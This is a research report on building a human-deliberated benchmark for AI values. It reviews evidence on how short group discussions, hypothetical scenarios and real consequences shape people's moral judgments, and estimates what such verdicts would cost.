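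None of these remedies requires participants to reply to one another. A simple rule would be to send each participant one opinion from the other side, ask for a written reply, and pass that reply to the opinion's author before either of them gives a final verdict. This might add five minutes per item to the 15 minutes that a Habermas Machine round takes. It would work best in evenly divided groups, because a lone dissenter in a group of ten would receive nine replies.

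## How much discussion time changes a judgment

A five-minute written reply adds a lot when each item gets only about ten minutes. An hour on the Stanford platform leaves about 40 minutes for the agenda if the group also writes questions for experts. That is about 13 minutes per item with three items and less than seven with six, including the introductory video and spoken prompt.

In a group of ten, each person therefore has between 40 and 80 seconds per item. A seven-minute item has room for about nine full turns, and an objection and its answer take two of them. *Deliberation* may be too strong a word for this. *Deliberative Distortions?* places deliberation at the high end of a continuum and discussion in which nobody says anything of substance at the low end. Organisers who want to call the result a deliberated verdict need evidence that a few minutes of talk changes judgments, and that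 it does so by giving people reasons.

### What counts as reflective change

Reflective change is the part of an opinion change that comes from weighing the reasons raised in a discussion. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they have to compare people who discussed an item with similar people who went through the same process without the discussion. The result depends on what else that process includes.

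Some of the change in people's answers is noise, from people who misread the question or never had a firm view. Researchers can measure this noise with a control group that answers twice, at the same interval, without discussion. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) make this distinction by defining persuasion as change in the systematic part of a person's preference.

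Noise also makes extreme answers move towards the middle when people are asked again, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose answers on a 0-to-10 scale average 5 and the correlation between first and second answers is 0.7. People who first answered 10 will then average about 8.5 the next time, and people who first answered 0 will average about 1.5. The two groups appear to have moved three points closer without any discussion. This misleads researchers who select the most extreme participants and measure how they changed. They can avoid it by asking everyone twice before the discussion, choosing people by their first answers and measuring change from their second.

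Briefing papers change minds as well. A group that reads the same material but never meets shows how much.

Conformity is the hardest effect to separate from persuasion, because people in a discussion hear both that everyone else disagrees with them and why. Researchers can show some people how the others voted without giving any reasons. They can also assign people to groups at random and check whether they move towards their group's initial majority. Collecting the final answers in private, as Deliberative Polls do, reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it.

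Counting changed answers misses people who think hard about an objection and keep their view. Niemeyer, in *How Deliberation Happens*, instead tries to measure how far citizens reason together. But benchmark designers mainly need to know whether the verdicts would differ without the discussion, and changed answers are the right measure of that.

### An example with numbers

Suppose 20% of people change their answer to a yes-or-no item after discussing it, while 12% of a comparison group change theirs without any discussion. Then 12 of the 20 percentage points, or three in five changes, would have happened anyway, and the discussion accounts for the other eight points.

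The discussion could have changed the final answers of anywhere from 8% to 32% of people. The share would be 32% if the discussion prevented 12% of people from changing their answers and led a different 20% to change theirs. The exact share is unknown because nobody can answer both with and without having had the discussion.

The benchmark's verdict depends on the net change in people's answers. Suppose 1,000 people start evenly split between yes and no, and 200 change their answer. If 130 move to yes and 70 to no, support rises from 50% to 56%. If 100 move each way, support stays at 50%, although just as many people have changed their minds.

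More comparison groups can divide up the eight points. In this table, the 12% and 20% are the figures above, and the two in between are invented for illustration:

| What people did between the two answers | Share who changed | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12% | |
| Read the briefing | 15% | 3 points |
| Read the briefing and saw how the group had voted | 17% | 2 points |
| Read the briefing and discussed the item | 20% | 3 points |

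The last three points are the closest estimate of reflective change. They are probably an overestimate, because people feel less pressure from a tally of votes than from seeing nine people on a screen.

These differences are far too small to detect on a single item. In the running example, thirty people discuss each item, so six would change their answers, compared with three or four who would have done so anyway. Distinguishing 20% from 12% reliably takes about 325 people in each condition, and distinguishing 20% from 17% takes about 2,600. Organisers can therefore estimate reflective change for a whole benchmark but can't tell which verdicts it affected most.

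### Taking the Deliberative Poll apart

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, separates the effect of a Deliberative Poll's discussions and expert panels from that of its briefing papers and informal talk, without denying anyone the formal sessions. In March 2002, 133 residents of New Haven, Connecticut, and its surrounding towns spent a weekend deliberating on whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share the property tax from new businesses.

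Everyone received briefing papers on both issues. On Saturday morning, eight small groups discussed the airport while the other eight discussed tax sharing, and in the afternoon they swapped. They all answered the survey by phone before the event, then again after the first session and at the end of the weekend. At the second survey, the two halves differed only in which issue they had discussed.

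The researchers scored opinions from −1 to 1, and the table shows how average scores moved. A positive shift on tax sharing means more support for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over local control. A negative shift on the airport means opinion moved away from expanding it and toward closing it to commercial flights.

| Issue | Groups | Shift by the middle survey | Shift after it |
|---|---|---|---|
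| Tax sharing | Discussed tax sharing first | +0.31 | +0.09 |
| Tax sharing | Discussed the airport first | −0.01 | +0.32 |
| Airport | Discussed the airport first | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Airport | Discussed tax sharing first | −0.08 | +0.03 |

On tax sharing, nearly all the change in opinion came from the formal sessions. People who had read the briefing but not yet discussed the issue hadn't changed their views, and once they discussed it, they shifted as far as the others. On the airport, people who hadn't discussed it shifted half as far as people who had, and the difference could be due to chance.

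Farrar and colleagues think this is because people had already made up their minds about the airport. The main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the previous year but had mentioned tax sharing only seven times. At the start, participants answered 39% of the factual questions about the airport correctly, compared with 25% of those about tax sharing. The explanation is plausible, but a comparison of only two issues can't establish it. If it is right, a few minutes of discussion might change verdicts on unfamiliar questions about chatbots but have little effect on verdicts on the death penalty.

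Discussion also changed how people ranked the options. The four options on tax sharing run from full local control to compulsory sharing. A ranking fits this line if the person likes options less the further they are from the favourite in either direction. The share of participants whose rankings fitted rose from 52% to 80% over the weekend. In the groups that discussed tax sharing first, it rose from 47% to 78% by the middle survey, compared with a rise from 56% to 63% in the other groups. Such a change would help a benchmark whose items ask people to rank several responses. If rankings don't fit a shared line, one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, which leaves no majority verdict to record.

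The design would be easy to copy online. Half the rooms could discuss items one and two first and the other half items three and four, with everyone answering all four halfway through. This would add a minute or two per room. If the rooms both talked among themselves and questioned experts, the design could not separate the effects of the two. The New Haven sessions included both, and Farrar and colleagues do not separate their effects either.

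Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues tested the effect of information without discussion in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse* (2020). They surveyed 2,001 adults across Tanzania about what the country should do with newly discovered natural gas. They showed 702 of them a half-hour video on the arguments for and against various policies, and invited 401 of those viewers to two days of group discussions and expert sessions in Dar es Salaam, which 370 attended. Interviewers phoned people again some weeks later.

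The video alone had no significant effect on any policy opinion, although people learned from it. The video and the event together raised support for exporting the gas and for spending the revenue on social services, each by about 0.3 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 62nd percentile of the original range of opinion. Support for paying the money out as cash fell by a similar amount, and support for public oversight rose by 0.14 standard deviations. Most people had wanted to spend the money soon instead of saving it, and that didn't change.

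Conformity doesn't seem to explain these shifts. The researchers randomly assigned people to groups of about 15 and reshuffled the groups halfway through. People did not move towards the view that most of their group had started with, or towards the facilitator's view. They also gave their final answers by phone, long after the groups had broken up.

The experiment is weaker evidence that discussion itself changes judgments, because it compares thirty minutes of video with two days that included questioning experts. Two days of lectures might have changed them as much. Fishkin also worked on both experiments, which test the method he devised.

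The closest match to an online hour is the immigration experiment by Minozzi and colleagues. Groups of two to nine people discussed six policies by text for 45 minutes to an hour, or roughly eight to ten minutes per policy. Discussion had almost double the overall effect of working through the material alone, but took about three times as long. Working alone took only 10 to 20 minutes and did at least as well on factual knowledge. The clearest advantages of discussion were in satisfaction, enthusiasm and people's own sense of having changed their minds. The experiment didn't measure how far their opinions on the six policies had moved, which is what a benchmark would record.

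### The case for private reflection

Goodin and Niemeyer (2003), in *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, argue that much of what matters in deliberation happens inside people's heads. They studied a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through a World Heritage rainforest in Australia. The jury had twelve members and lasted four days, according to Participedia. The jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer call the thinking in that earlier phase "deliberation within", and suggest it might be possible to prompt it in the wider public.

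The jury had only twelve people and, as Minozzi and colleagues point out, no control group. The jurors also received information before they talked, so opinions that were easy to change could already have changed by the time discussion began. If they had talked first and then read, discussion might have had the larger effect. The New Haven design avoids this problem by comparing people at the same moment.

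The disagreement is partly about where deliberation begins. A jury hears from experts during its information phase, whereas New Haven counted the expert panels as part of deliberation. If expert answers are what changes minds, both studies could be right about what they measured. Benchmark designers would then have more reason to worry about dropping the expert panel than about shortening the discussion.

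The benchmark's organisers may not care whether a change came from reading or talking, as long as people have considered both sides. For them, the practical lesson is to give people time to read and think before they talk.

### Discussions of a minute or two

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues have tested much shorter discussions with audiences at live events, giving groups a minute or two per question. In an experiment published in 2018, 5,180 people estimated quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, agreed on answers in groups of five, and then revised their own estimates. The average of four groups' agreed answers was closer to the truth than the average of the thousands of initial estimates.

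This is impressive, but a group can quickly improve an estimate by listening to someone who has seen the tower or by discarding a wild guess. These methods have no obvious counterpart when people disagree about what a chatbot owes a worried parent.

The team's 2019 experiments came closer to that kind of question. Participants, 3,288 in one study and 582 in another, rated how acceptable a controversial action was in several moral scenarios. They then met in groups of three and tried to agree on a rating. Groups that agreed often had a confident member with a moderate opinion, whose view carried the most weight, and other members with extreme opinions they were unsure of.

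Strangers can sometimes agree on a rating for a moral question in very little time, but a rating that all three members of a group accept may be a compromise that none of them would have chosen alone. A benchmark that recorded agreed ratings would skew towards the views of confident moderates, and its ratings would not show whether group members had been persuaded or had split the difference.

### What the curve might look like

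None of these experiments randomly assigned people different amounts of time to discuss the same question. The Stanford platform's records don't isolate the effect of time either. Scheduled room time ranged from 0.7 hours for a discussion of energy in Hong Kong to 7.5 hours for one on Chile's constitution, but the people and topics differed too. Time also varies between rooms with the same agenda because groups can vote to move on, but the groups that finish early are probably the ones that agreed from the start.

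The best hint comes from New Haven, where the groups that discussed tax sharing first had made more than three quarters of their total shift by the middle survey. A Sunday session that returned to both issues added little. Discussion therefore seems to change judgments less after the first few hours on an issue, but these results don't show how much judgments change in the first few minutes.

Two different curves fit this evidence. Judgments might change quickly at first and then level off. If the change grew with the square root of time, cutting a discussion from ten minutes to five would keep about 70% of it, and a room that covered eight items instead of four would produce more change in total. Or judgments might change little until everyone has spoken and people begin to answer each other. If that takes seven minutes, a five-minute discussion would lose almost all of the effect, and a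 room that doubled its number of items would spend most of the hour on discussions that changed little.

Organisers could test the effect of discussion time directly by picking 100 items and having three rooms discuss each one for five minutes, three for ten and three for twenty, while another group only read the briefing. The rooms would take about 1,900 participant-hours, or only 5% of the running example's total. Each length would yield 3,000 pairs of answers, enough to detect a gap of three or four percentage points in the share that changed. Organisers would need to turn off the vote that lets groups move on early, so that every group used its full time.

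### Whether the change lasts

In Tanzania, the shifts were still there weeks after the event, but the researchers didn't poll people as they left, so we can't tell how much the shifts had already faded. The New Haven poll ended on the Sunday, and Minozzi and colleagues surveyed people right after the session. Researchers surveyed participants in the American climate poll again after a year, but the results they reported from that survey were voting intentions.

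These studies give no evidence on whether the effects of discussions shorter than an hour last. This is a serious gap, because a verdict that people abandon within a month is a poor standard for judging a model over several years.

Organisers could check whether changes in judgment last by asking a third of the participants the same questions again a month later. In the running example, about 5,000 people would answer roughly ten items each, taking perhaps 400 hours in total. Organisers would also need to ask the comparison group again, or they would mistake noise for fading. Reaching people again would be harder. Sandefur and colleagues managed to re-interview 93% of their original respondents, but they had given each one a free mobile phone.

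### What five minutes can produce

A group of ten that spends five minutes on an item has time for six or seven full turns, so at least three people never speak. In a group of three, each person has 100 seconds. Most of what could happen in five minutes is modest. Someone may point out that the others have misread the question, or mention a consequence that the briefing left out. People also learn that others disagree with them, and may move closer together as a result. People's judgments did move closer together after the five-minute charity discussions, but no comparison group answered twice without talking, so the discussions may not have caused the change.

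An organiser who gives each item five minutes can fairly describe the verdicts as people's answers after reading both sides and hearing a few reactions. The organiser would need a comparison group to claim that the discussion changed their judgments, and a later survey to claim that they would stand by the result. Until someone has tested how judgments change with discussion time, benchmark organisers should at least publish how many minutes each group spent on an item next to its verdict. Users who distrust the shortest discussions could then leave those verdicts out and see whether the models' scores change.

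## Invented scenarios and decisions with consequences

More time to discuss an item helps only if people use it to think, and they may not bother if nothing depends on their answer. Assemblies usually discuss real policy, and the Finnish deliberators debated the kind of proposals parliament has to consider. Most benchmark items, however, are invented. A group may decide that a chatbot should alert a worried parent, but the parent does not exist and nobody will act on the decision.

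### Why consequences might make people think harder

Fishkin and colleagues draw on the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who in 1990 distinguished two motives behind people's reasoning. People with a directional motive look for reasons to keep the view they already hold, while people with an accuracy motive try to get the answer right. Kunda concluded that people aim for accuracy if they expect their opinions to count and must explain them to others. Applied to a benchmark, this suggests the following argument:

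1. People weigh reasons more carefully when they expect their view to matter and have to defend it.
2. People who judge invented items do not expect their view to matter.
3. Their verdicts are therefore likely to be less considered than an assembly's.

Deliberative Polls are consistent with the claim about careful weighing but do not test it. Fishkin and colleagues used the claim to predict that discussion would bring Republicans and Democrats closer together on climate policy. Republicans did move a long way, but the poll did not give some participants more reason than others to think their answers mattered.

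The claim about invented items covers only half of Kunda's conclusion, because people still have to defend their views on invented items. Someone who wants a chatbot to keep a teenager's secret has to explain why to nine other people, whether or not the teenager exists. An assembly member's influence is also easy to overstate, since many assemblies only advise. The economist Anthony Downs argued that voters have little reason to study the issues because one vote hardly ever changes the outcome. A participant in the running example has a thirtieth of the say on an item, far more than a voter in a national election. But the item is only one of 5,000, and the participant may reasonably doubt that any model will change because of it.

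Realistic dilemmas may hold people's attention better than trolley dilemmas without changing their verdicts. *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life* compared choices that people had faced in historic events with trolley dilemmas, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Participants spent longer on the historic cases and found them easier to take seriously. But *Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment*, with about 140 participants, found that perceived realism did not predict people's answers.

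### Money against a stranger's pain

Real consequences can greatly change people's choices. In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) gave 20 people £20 each, which they could spend to protect a stranger from electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, paying £1 cancelled the shock, paying less weakened it, and paying nothing left it at full strength. At the end, a random multiplier could turn the remaining money into as much as £200. Participants met the stranger, felt a mild sample shock and watched the stranger's hand react on video. The stranger was working with the researchers, and the videos were prerecorded.

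Another 26 people read a short description of the choice and said what they would do. On average they said they would keep £1.53, whereas the people with real money kept £12.52. Everyone with real money kept some of it, compared with 7% of those who imagined the choice. The researchers had asked 88 other people to predict the result, and 74% wrongly expected people to keep less when the shocks and money were real.

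Economists call this kind of gap hypothetical bias. People tend to say they would pay more for a good cause than they do when someone collects the money. Here, people said they would give up £18.47 to spare the stranger, about two and a half times the £7.48 that others actually gave up. Evans and Brandt (2019) cite research suggesting that people make hypothetical and real decisions in similar ways when choosing between risky bets, or between smaller payments now and larger ones later. The bias probably has the most effect on benchmark items that ask what someone should sacrifice for others.

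A follow-up by FeldmanHall and colleagues suggests that the gap depended less on consequences than on how vividly people could picture the choice. The researchers ran three more imaginary versions, each more detailed than the last. In the most detailed one, 15 people met the stranger, felt the sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, knowing that the money and shocks were imaginary. These participants kept almost exactly as much as the people with real money. If their choices varied about as much as those in the real version, the true difference was probably no more than £3.50, compared with the £11 gap for the short description.

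The groups were small, but the result is encouraging for a benchmark. A longer written description also narrowed the gap, though by much less than the full laboratory routine did. Organisers can add detail to an item far more easily than they can make its scenario real.

### Mice and human volunteers

The real version of the shock task added both a consequence and a temptation, since people could keep the money. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn et al., 2018) used a dilemma without that temptation. Each of 192 students saw a cage with five mice and another with one, both wired to a shock machine. The experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock after 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse, and then started the timer. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

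In the laboratory, 16% of the students let the five mice take the shock, compared with 34% of those who imagined the choice. The students had nothing to gain either way, so self-interest can't explain the difference. The comparison has weaknesses, however. The researchers did not assign students to the two versions at random, and those who imagined the choice had just answered ten other hypothetical dilemmas. The machine delivered no shocks, and many students suspected this. On average, they thought there was a 55% chance that no shock would come.

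The students had also answered hypothetical dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. Their answers predicted choices in the group given the imagined version but not in the group given the real one. Evans and Brandt object that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not show that the groups differ. When they compared the groups directly, the difference was not significant, and the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized one. The hypothetical answers did predict how students felt about the real choice, as those who had favoured sacrificing one to save several doubted their decision less.

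Bostyn's team later replaced the mice with people, and this time the shocks were real. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 participants chose whether to let two people receive painful but safe shocks or redirect the shocks to a third person. Hypothetical answers predicted these choices moderately well according to the study's abstract, though Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. When participants faced the same choice again, about a third switched, mostly to share the pain fairly. Others gave reasons that trolley dilemmas rarely raise, and one thought that the two people sitting together at least had each other.

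Benchmark items usually have no history, so a group can't consider who has already suffered unless the writer mentions it. Here too, a more detailed scenario might largely substitute for a real one.

### Which answer a benchmark should want

The strongest reason to use an invented case is that it can remove the self-interest that distorts real decisions. A benchmark doesn't need to predict what people do under temptation. If an item asks whether a chatbot should help someone profit from another person's pain, the people who said they would keep £1.53 gave a better standard than those who actually kept £12.52, few of whom would defend their choice as a rule for others.

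The argument is weaker when the chooser has nothing to gain, as in the mouse study. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that people may use hypothetical answers to show others how principled they are, so an invented case can remove the motive of personal gain but leave the wish to look good. Even so, the experiments show that real consequences can change answers, but not that they make people think better. Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, argue that researchers can't infer how someone reasoned from whether they acted. A student might press the button after careful thought, or by mistake.

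What people would do can also differ from what they think is right. Colman and colleagues (2019) point out that participants in the mouse study were asked whether they would press the button, which is not a moral judgment. Participants in the Covid-19 study answered both kinds of question, and were more willing to say they would sacrifice someone than to judge it right. Value items should therefore ask what the chatbot ought to do, which makes the gap between real and imagined behaviour less of a worry.

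People also decided alone in these experiments. A group might narrow the gap by pointing out consequences that a lone reader overlooks, or widen it if members compete to sound principled.

### Making verdicts count

The simplest way to add a consequence is to tell groups what will happen to their verdicts. Organisers can truthfully say that the verdicts will be used to score language models, which costs nothing even for 5,000 items. They should also say which developers, if any, have agreed to publish their scores. Telling participants that they are "shaping the future of AI" would be misleading if no developer had promised anything.

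Telling participants that their verdicts will train models gives them more reason to care, but organisers would first need a developer's commitment. Items used for training also couldn't fairly test the model afterwards, because it would already have learned the answers. Organisers could give developers 4,000 items for training, keep 1,000 for scoring, and tell each group which kind it was discussing.

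Higher stakes also encourage strategic answers. On a 0-to-10 scale, someone who wants the group's average to rise from 6 to 8 has a reason to answer 10, whatever their actual view. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow this kind of exaggeration.

A random draw can make every decision potentially real while the organisers carry out only a few. *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) applied this method to the trolley dilemma, putting other participants' $1 bonuses on the tracks instead of people. Each of 301 participants decided what to do in 15 scenarios, knowing that one scenario would count and that a randomly chosen participant would decide it. The decider's own bonus was safe, so the choice affected other people's money without tempting the decider to protect their own. This design implies that only one of about 4,500 decisions took effect.

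Participants had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, and some of those answers predicted their new choices. People who had not diverted the trolley to save lives were more likely to let it destroy more bonuses than necessary. This is modest evidence that invented cases reveal something stable about people. It does not show that a tiny chance of a $1 loss made anyone think harder, because nobody faced the same scenarios without real money at stake.

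### One dilemma in two versions

Suppose a benchmark item reads: "A student asks a tutoring chatbot to write an essay that is due tomorrow. Should the chatbot write it?" To give the choice real consequences, the organisers would need a college that runs such a chatbot and agrees to adopt either answer. The item might then read: "Next term, this college's chatbot will either write essays on request or refuse and offer help with an outline. If we draw this item, the chatbot will do what most of the thirty people discussing it choose."

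Participants would now have reason to ask how the college marks essays and whether poorer students rely on the chatbot more. They might discuss the question more carefully, but their verdict would be about this college, while the benchmark needs one about tutoring chatbots in general. Organisers would also have to keep the college's students out of the group, or self-interest would again influence the verdict. The rule would still affect those students, so the college should at least tell them about it and let them use another tutor.

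This could not work for thousands of items. The organisers would need a partner for every item that might be drawn, including those that never were. If they found partners for 200 items and drew ten, each item would have a 5% chance of taking effect. The gravest items would have to be left out, because no responsible partner would let this process decide whether a chatbot hides a child's self-harm from parents. The draw would therefore suit minor policy questions best, although careful thought matters most for the grave ones.

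Items about dividing resources are easier to give real consequences, because the organisers can carry out the verdict with a donation, as in the charity experiments of Parisi and colleagues. Letting 75 of the 3,750 rooms, chosen at random, each decide how to spend $100 would cost $7,500. Participants must understand the rules for this to work, and Parisi and colleagues checked that theirs did before the discussions began.

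Laboratory researchers can pretend that a choice has consequences, as the early shock studies did. An ethics board approved the mouse study, and an experimenter told each student immediately afterwards that the mice were unharmed. A benchmark should not copy this deception, because with about 15,500 participants it would soon become known, and organisers who want the public to trust the verdicts can't get them by lying.

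Kunda's other condition, having to share reasons, needs no outside partner. Organisers could ask participants to spend two minutes per item writing down their reasons for someone from another room to read. This would involve no deception and would work for every item, but it would add 5,000 hours to the running example's 37,500. Participants might also choose reasons that look good to a stranger, so they should still give their final answers in private.

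Before paying for any of this, organisers could test whether consequences affect how groups deliberate. They could run three extra rooms for each of 200 items and tell the participants, truthfully, that their verdicts would not count towards any model's score, while those in the ordinary rooms would know that theirs did. The extra rooms would take 1,500 participant-hours, 4% of the total. Organisers could then compare how many distinct arguments participants raised in each kind of room and how many people changed their answers. They could also ask everyone again a month later, since people should be more likely to stand by a verdict they had considered carefully. If the results were similar, organisers would do better to spend their money on more detailed scenarios than on more powerful consequences.

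## What a deliberated verdict costs

Participants' time is the easiest cost of a deliberated verdict to calculate, and organisers also have to pay for everything that gets people into a room with something to discuss. The cost of one verdict is:

cost per item = (groups per item × group size × hours per item × hourly pay) + (fixed costs ÷ number of items)

The first bracket is participants' pay. Groups per item is the number of separate rooms that discuss the item, and group size is the number of people in each. Hours per item is the paid length of a session divided by the number of items it covers, so four items in a one-hour session take a quarter of an hour each. Fixed costs cover recruitment, briefing materials, software and supervision, and are divided by the number of items in the benchmark.

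Parisi and colleagues paid the participants in their charity experiments $15 an hour in late 2025, through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. At that rate, three groups of ten cost 3 × 10 × 0.25 hours × $15 = $112.50 per item, or $562,500 for the running example's 5,000 items. Twenty groups cost $750 per item, or $3.75 million.

Thirty crowdworkers who each judged the item alone for a minute would cost $7.50, or $37,500 for the whole benchmark. Both methods use thirty people at the same hourly rate, but deliberation costs fifteen times as much because it takes each person fifteen minutes instead of one. These figures cover only pay.

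### Paid time and talking time

Researchers also have to pay participants for the time they aren't talking. In the larger charity experiment, participants had three five-minute discussions but took 52.8 minutes on average, because they also read instructions, divided the money before and after each discussion, and filled in surveys. At $15 an hour, each person's time cost $13.20 on average, including $3.75 for the discussions.

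People waste less time in a one-hour room because they read the instructions once and then talk for most of the hour. But they still have to answer every item twice and read the arguments. If these tasks and waiting for the room to fill took 20 minutes per session, pay in the running example would rise by a third, to $150 per item.

Dropout also raises the cost. Parisi and colleagues recruited 1,054 people but could use data from only 879, because they excluded a whole group if any member left. If they had paid everyone in full, each usable participant would have cost a fifth more.

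That rule would discard too many groups if the groups were larger. If each person has a 6% chance of leaving, a group of three stays complete 83% of the time, about the share of participants that the charity experiments kept, but a group of ten does so only 54% of the time. A benchmark would have to keep the incomplete groups and accept that some verdicts rest on fewer than thirty people.

### What organisers have paid

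Citizens' assemblies cost far more per person than an online experiment. Involve's *How much does a citizens' assembly cost?* puts the price at £150,000 to £750,000 for 50 to 250 people. Involve is a British charity that runs such events, so it knows the market but also sells its services there. If the smallest assembly costs the least and the largest the most, both come to £3,000 per participant. Involve says the price also depends on the length of the deliberation, how much of it is online, and how much communication and follow-up the organisers want.

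A separate indicative budget in Involve's *Frequently asked questions* shows how little of this reaches participants. For a local assembly in which about 50 people spend 32 hours learning, deliberating and deciding, it puts participant costs at £20,000–£30,000, or £400–£600 each. These include inviting and selecting people, as well as a gift of about £75 a day. With eight-hour days, the gifts would total about £15,000, leaving £5,000–£15,000 for other participant costs. If the whole assembly cost £150,000, participant costs would be 13% to 20% of the budget.

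Costs elsewhere vary even more. *Before the Assembly*, a guide from DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, gives $26,000 for a small local assembly in Brazil and several million euros for a large national one in France. It says much of the money goes to members' pay and skilled facilitators. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that Boulder, Colorado, pays each assembly member $1,000, and that these stipends are among the assembly's largest costs. An assembly on youth homelessness in Deschutes County, Oregon, received $300,000 in private money alongside a federal housing grant.

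Deliberative Polls take less of each person's time than most assemblies do. The Finnish Citizens' Parliament paid each participant €200 for a weekend, whether they met in a hotel or online. The platform recorded 934 participant-hours in its Finnish rooms, and the 237 people in those rooms received €47,400, or about €51 per hour of room time. They also filled in four questionnaires, read a briefing and attended hearings with experts, so their pay per hour of total time was lower.

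These figures cover different things:

| Event | Cost per participant | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| British citizens' assembly (Involve) | about £3,000 | The whole process |
| Local British assembly, 32 hours (Involve) | £400–£600 | Invitations, selection and gifts |
| Boulder assembly (New America) | $1,000 | Stipend only |
| Finnish Deliberative Poll, all settings (Grönlund and colleagues) | €200 | Payment only |
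| Charity experiment, text chat (Parisi and colleagues) | about $13 | Pay for 53 minutes |

The formula's $15 rate is low. It pays people who already do paid studies online, while the Finnish organisers had to persuade randomly chosen citizens to give up a weekend. At the Finnish rate per hour of room time, the running example would cost about €1.9 million in pay, or €380 per item. At an assembly's rate of £3,000 for 32 hours, it would cost £3.5 million.

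### Is automated moderation cheaper?

In Lovio's account, Kaisa Herne, who led the Finnish experiment with Kimmo Grönlund, calls automated online discussion "considerably less expensive" but gives no figures and doesn't say what she is comparing it with. She could mean the hotel or Zoom with human moderators. Only the second comparison would show how much automating the moderator saves.

In the Finnish design, only the hotel groups had their travel, rooms and meals covered. The hotel and Zoom groups shared more than 20 moderators, according to Jäske, and these moderators attended four training events. The 30,000 invitations, the briefing checked by outside specialists and the nine experts who answered questions served all the groups.

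To get a rough idea of the savings, suppose that travel, hotel and meals cost €260 per person, that a moderator earned €600 for a weekend with a group of ten, and that the shared costs came to about €200,000, or €300 per person. Only the €200 payment in this table is a real figure:

| Cost per participant | Hotel | Zoom, human moderator | Automated platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | €200 | €200 | €200 |
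| Travel, hotel and meals | €260 | €0 | €0 |
| Moderator | €60 | €60 | €0 |
| Share of common costs | €300 | €300 | €300 |
| Total | €820 | €560 | €500 |

The automated platform is 39% cheaper than the hotel, which fits Herne's description. But €260 of the €320 saving comes from participants staying at home. Compared with Zoom, automation saves only 11%. Doubling the cost of moderators to allow for training would raise that saving to 19%, and any charge for the platform would lower it.

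Nesta also says, again without giving figures, that its online workshops were cheaper than its in-person ones. The same facilitators ran both, so any saving came from meeting online. Herne's statement is therefore probably right about automated online discussion as a package, but overstated if it means that the software produces most of the saving.

Automating moderation also saves proportionally less in larger groups. In an hour-long meeting, a moderator paid $30 adds two thirds to the pay of three participants earning $15 each, but only a fifth to that of ten. For five-minute discussions, though, Parisi and colleagues considered human facilitators too expensive.

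### The rest of the bill

The formula treats recruitment, briefing and supervision as fixed costs, which makes sense for a single event. Most of these costs grow with the size of a benchmark, because each new item needs its own arguments, more rooms need more people, and running more rooms at once requires more supervisors.

Gelauff and colleagues describe recruitment as a fixed expense of holding a deliberation, online or not, but its cost grows with the number of participants, and the running example needs about 15,500. At the Finnish Citizens' Parliament's response rate, that would take about 200,000 invitations if the benchmark accepted every volunteer, and nearly 700,000 if it chose among them as the Finnish organisers did. If each invitation cost $1 to print and post, recruitment would cost $13 to $45 per participant.

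The table below gives one possible fuller estimate for the running example. The hours come from earlier estimates in this report, except for two assumptions, which are 20 extra minutes per participant per session and two supervisors or helpers for every ten rooms. All prices except participants' pay are also assumptions.

| Cost | How it is calculated | Total | Per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 37,500 hours at $15 | $562,500 | $112.50 |
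| Reading, surveys and waiting | 12,500 hours at $15 | $187,500 | $37.50 |
| Recruitment | 15,500 people at $20 | $310,000 | $62.00 |
| Writing and checking agendas | 15,000 hours at $50 | $750,000 | $150.00 |
| Supervisors and helpdesk | 750 hours at $30 | $22,500 | $4.50 |
| Software and management | One sum | $200,000 | $40.00 |
| Total | | $2,032,500 | $406.50 |

Discussion costs $112.50, just over a quarter of the total. The largest cost is preparing the agendas, work that participants never see.

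Human moderators would add $112,500, or about 6%, and perhaps twice that if they needed an hour to prepare for each room. Having a language model draft the agendas, with people only checking them, would save $500,000, or a quarter of the total. For a benchmark, automating agenda writing would therefore save several times as much as automating moderation, but it is riskier because the model selects the arguments people consider.

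Making the benchmark larger barely lowers the cost per item, because only software and management are fixed costs. Going from 5,000 items to 50,000 would cut it from $406.50 to about $370. Using more groups per item spreads the cost of the agendas over more discussion. With twenty groups, each item would cost about $1,630, four times as much for almost seven times the discussion.

The estimate leaves out the expert panel. The Finnish organisers held three hearings, each with a neutral expert and two others. If each of the benchmark's 1,250 agendas had a half-hour panel of three experts paid $100 each, the experts would cost $375,000. Paying participants to watch would cost another $281,000. Together these would add about $131 per item, more than the cost of the discussion itself.

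### Costs that software leaves alone

Automation cannot shorten the time a person needs to hear an argument and answer it. Paying participants for their time, including reading and surveys, makes up 37% of the estimated cost, and even a language model that moderated perfectly would not reduce that amount. It falls only if people discuss fewer items, discuss them faster or accept a lower rate.

Organizers who use deliberation software still have to recruit participants. DemocracyNext allows two months for the selection lottery and recommends a hotline for people who receive an invitation. Organizers of online events also have to pay for supervisors, a helpdesk and any help with childcare or internet access.

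Keeping an assembly independent also costs money. DemocracyNext recommends separating the body that commissions an assembly from the one that runs it, with an oversight group to scrutinise both and a content group of specialists to choose the evidence. A benchmark needs this independence more than most assemblies do, because AI developers care about the results and may be paying for them. A developer could save part of the $750,000 by having its own staff write the agendas, but few outsiders would then trust the verdicts.

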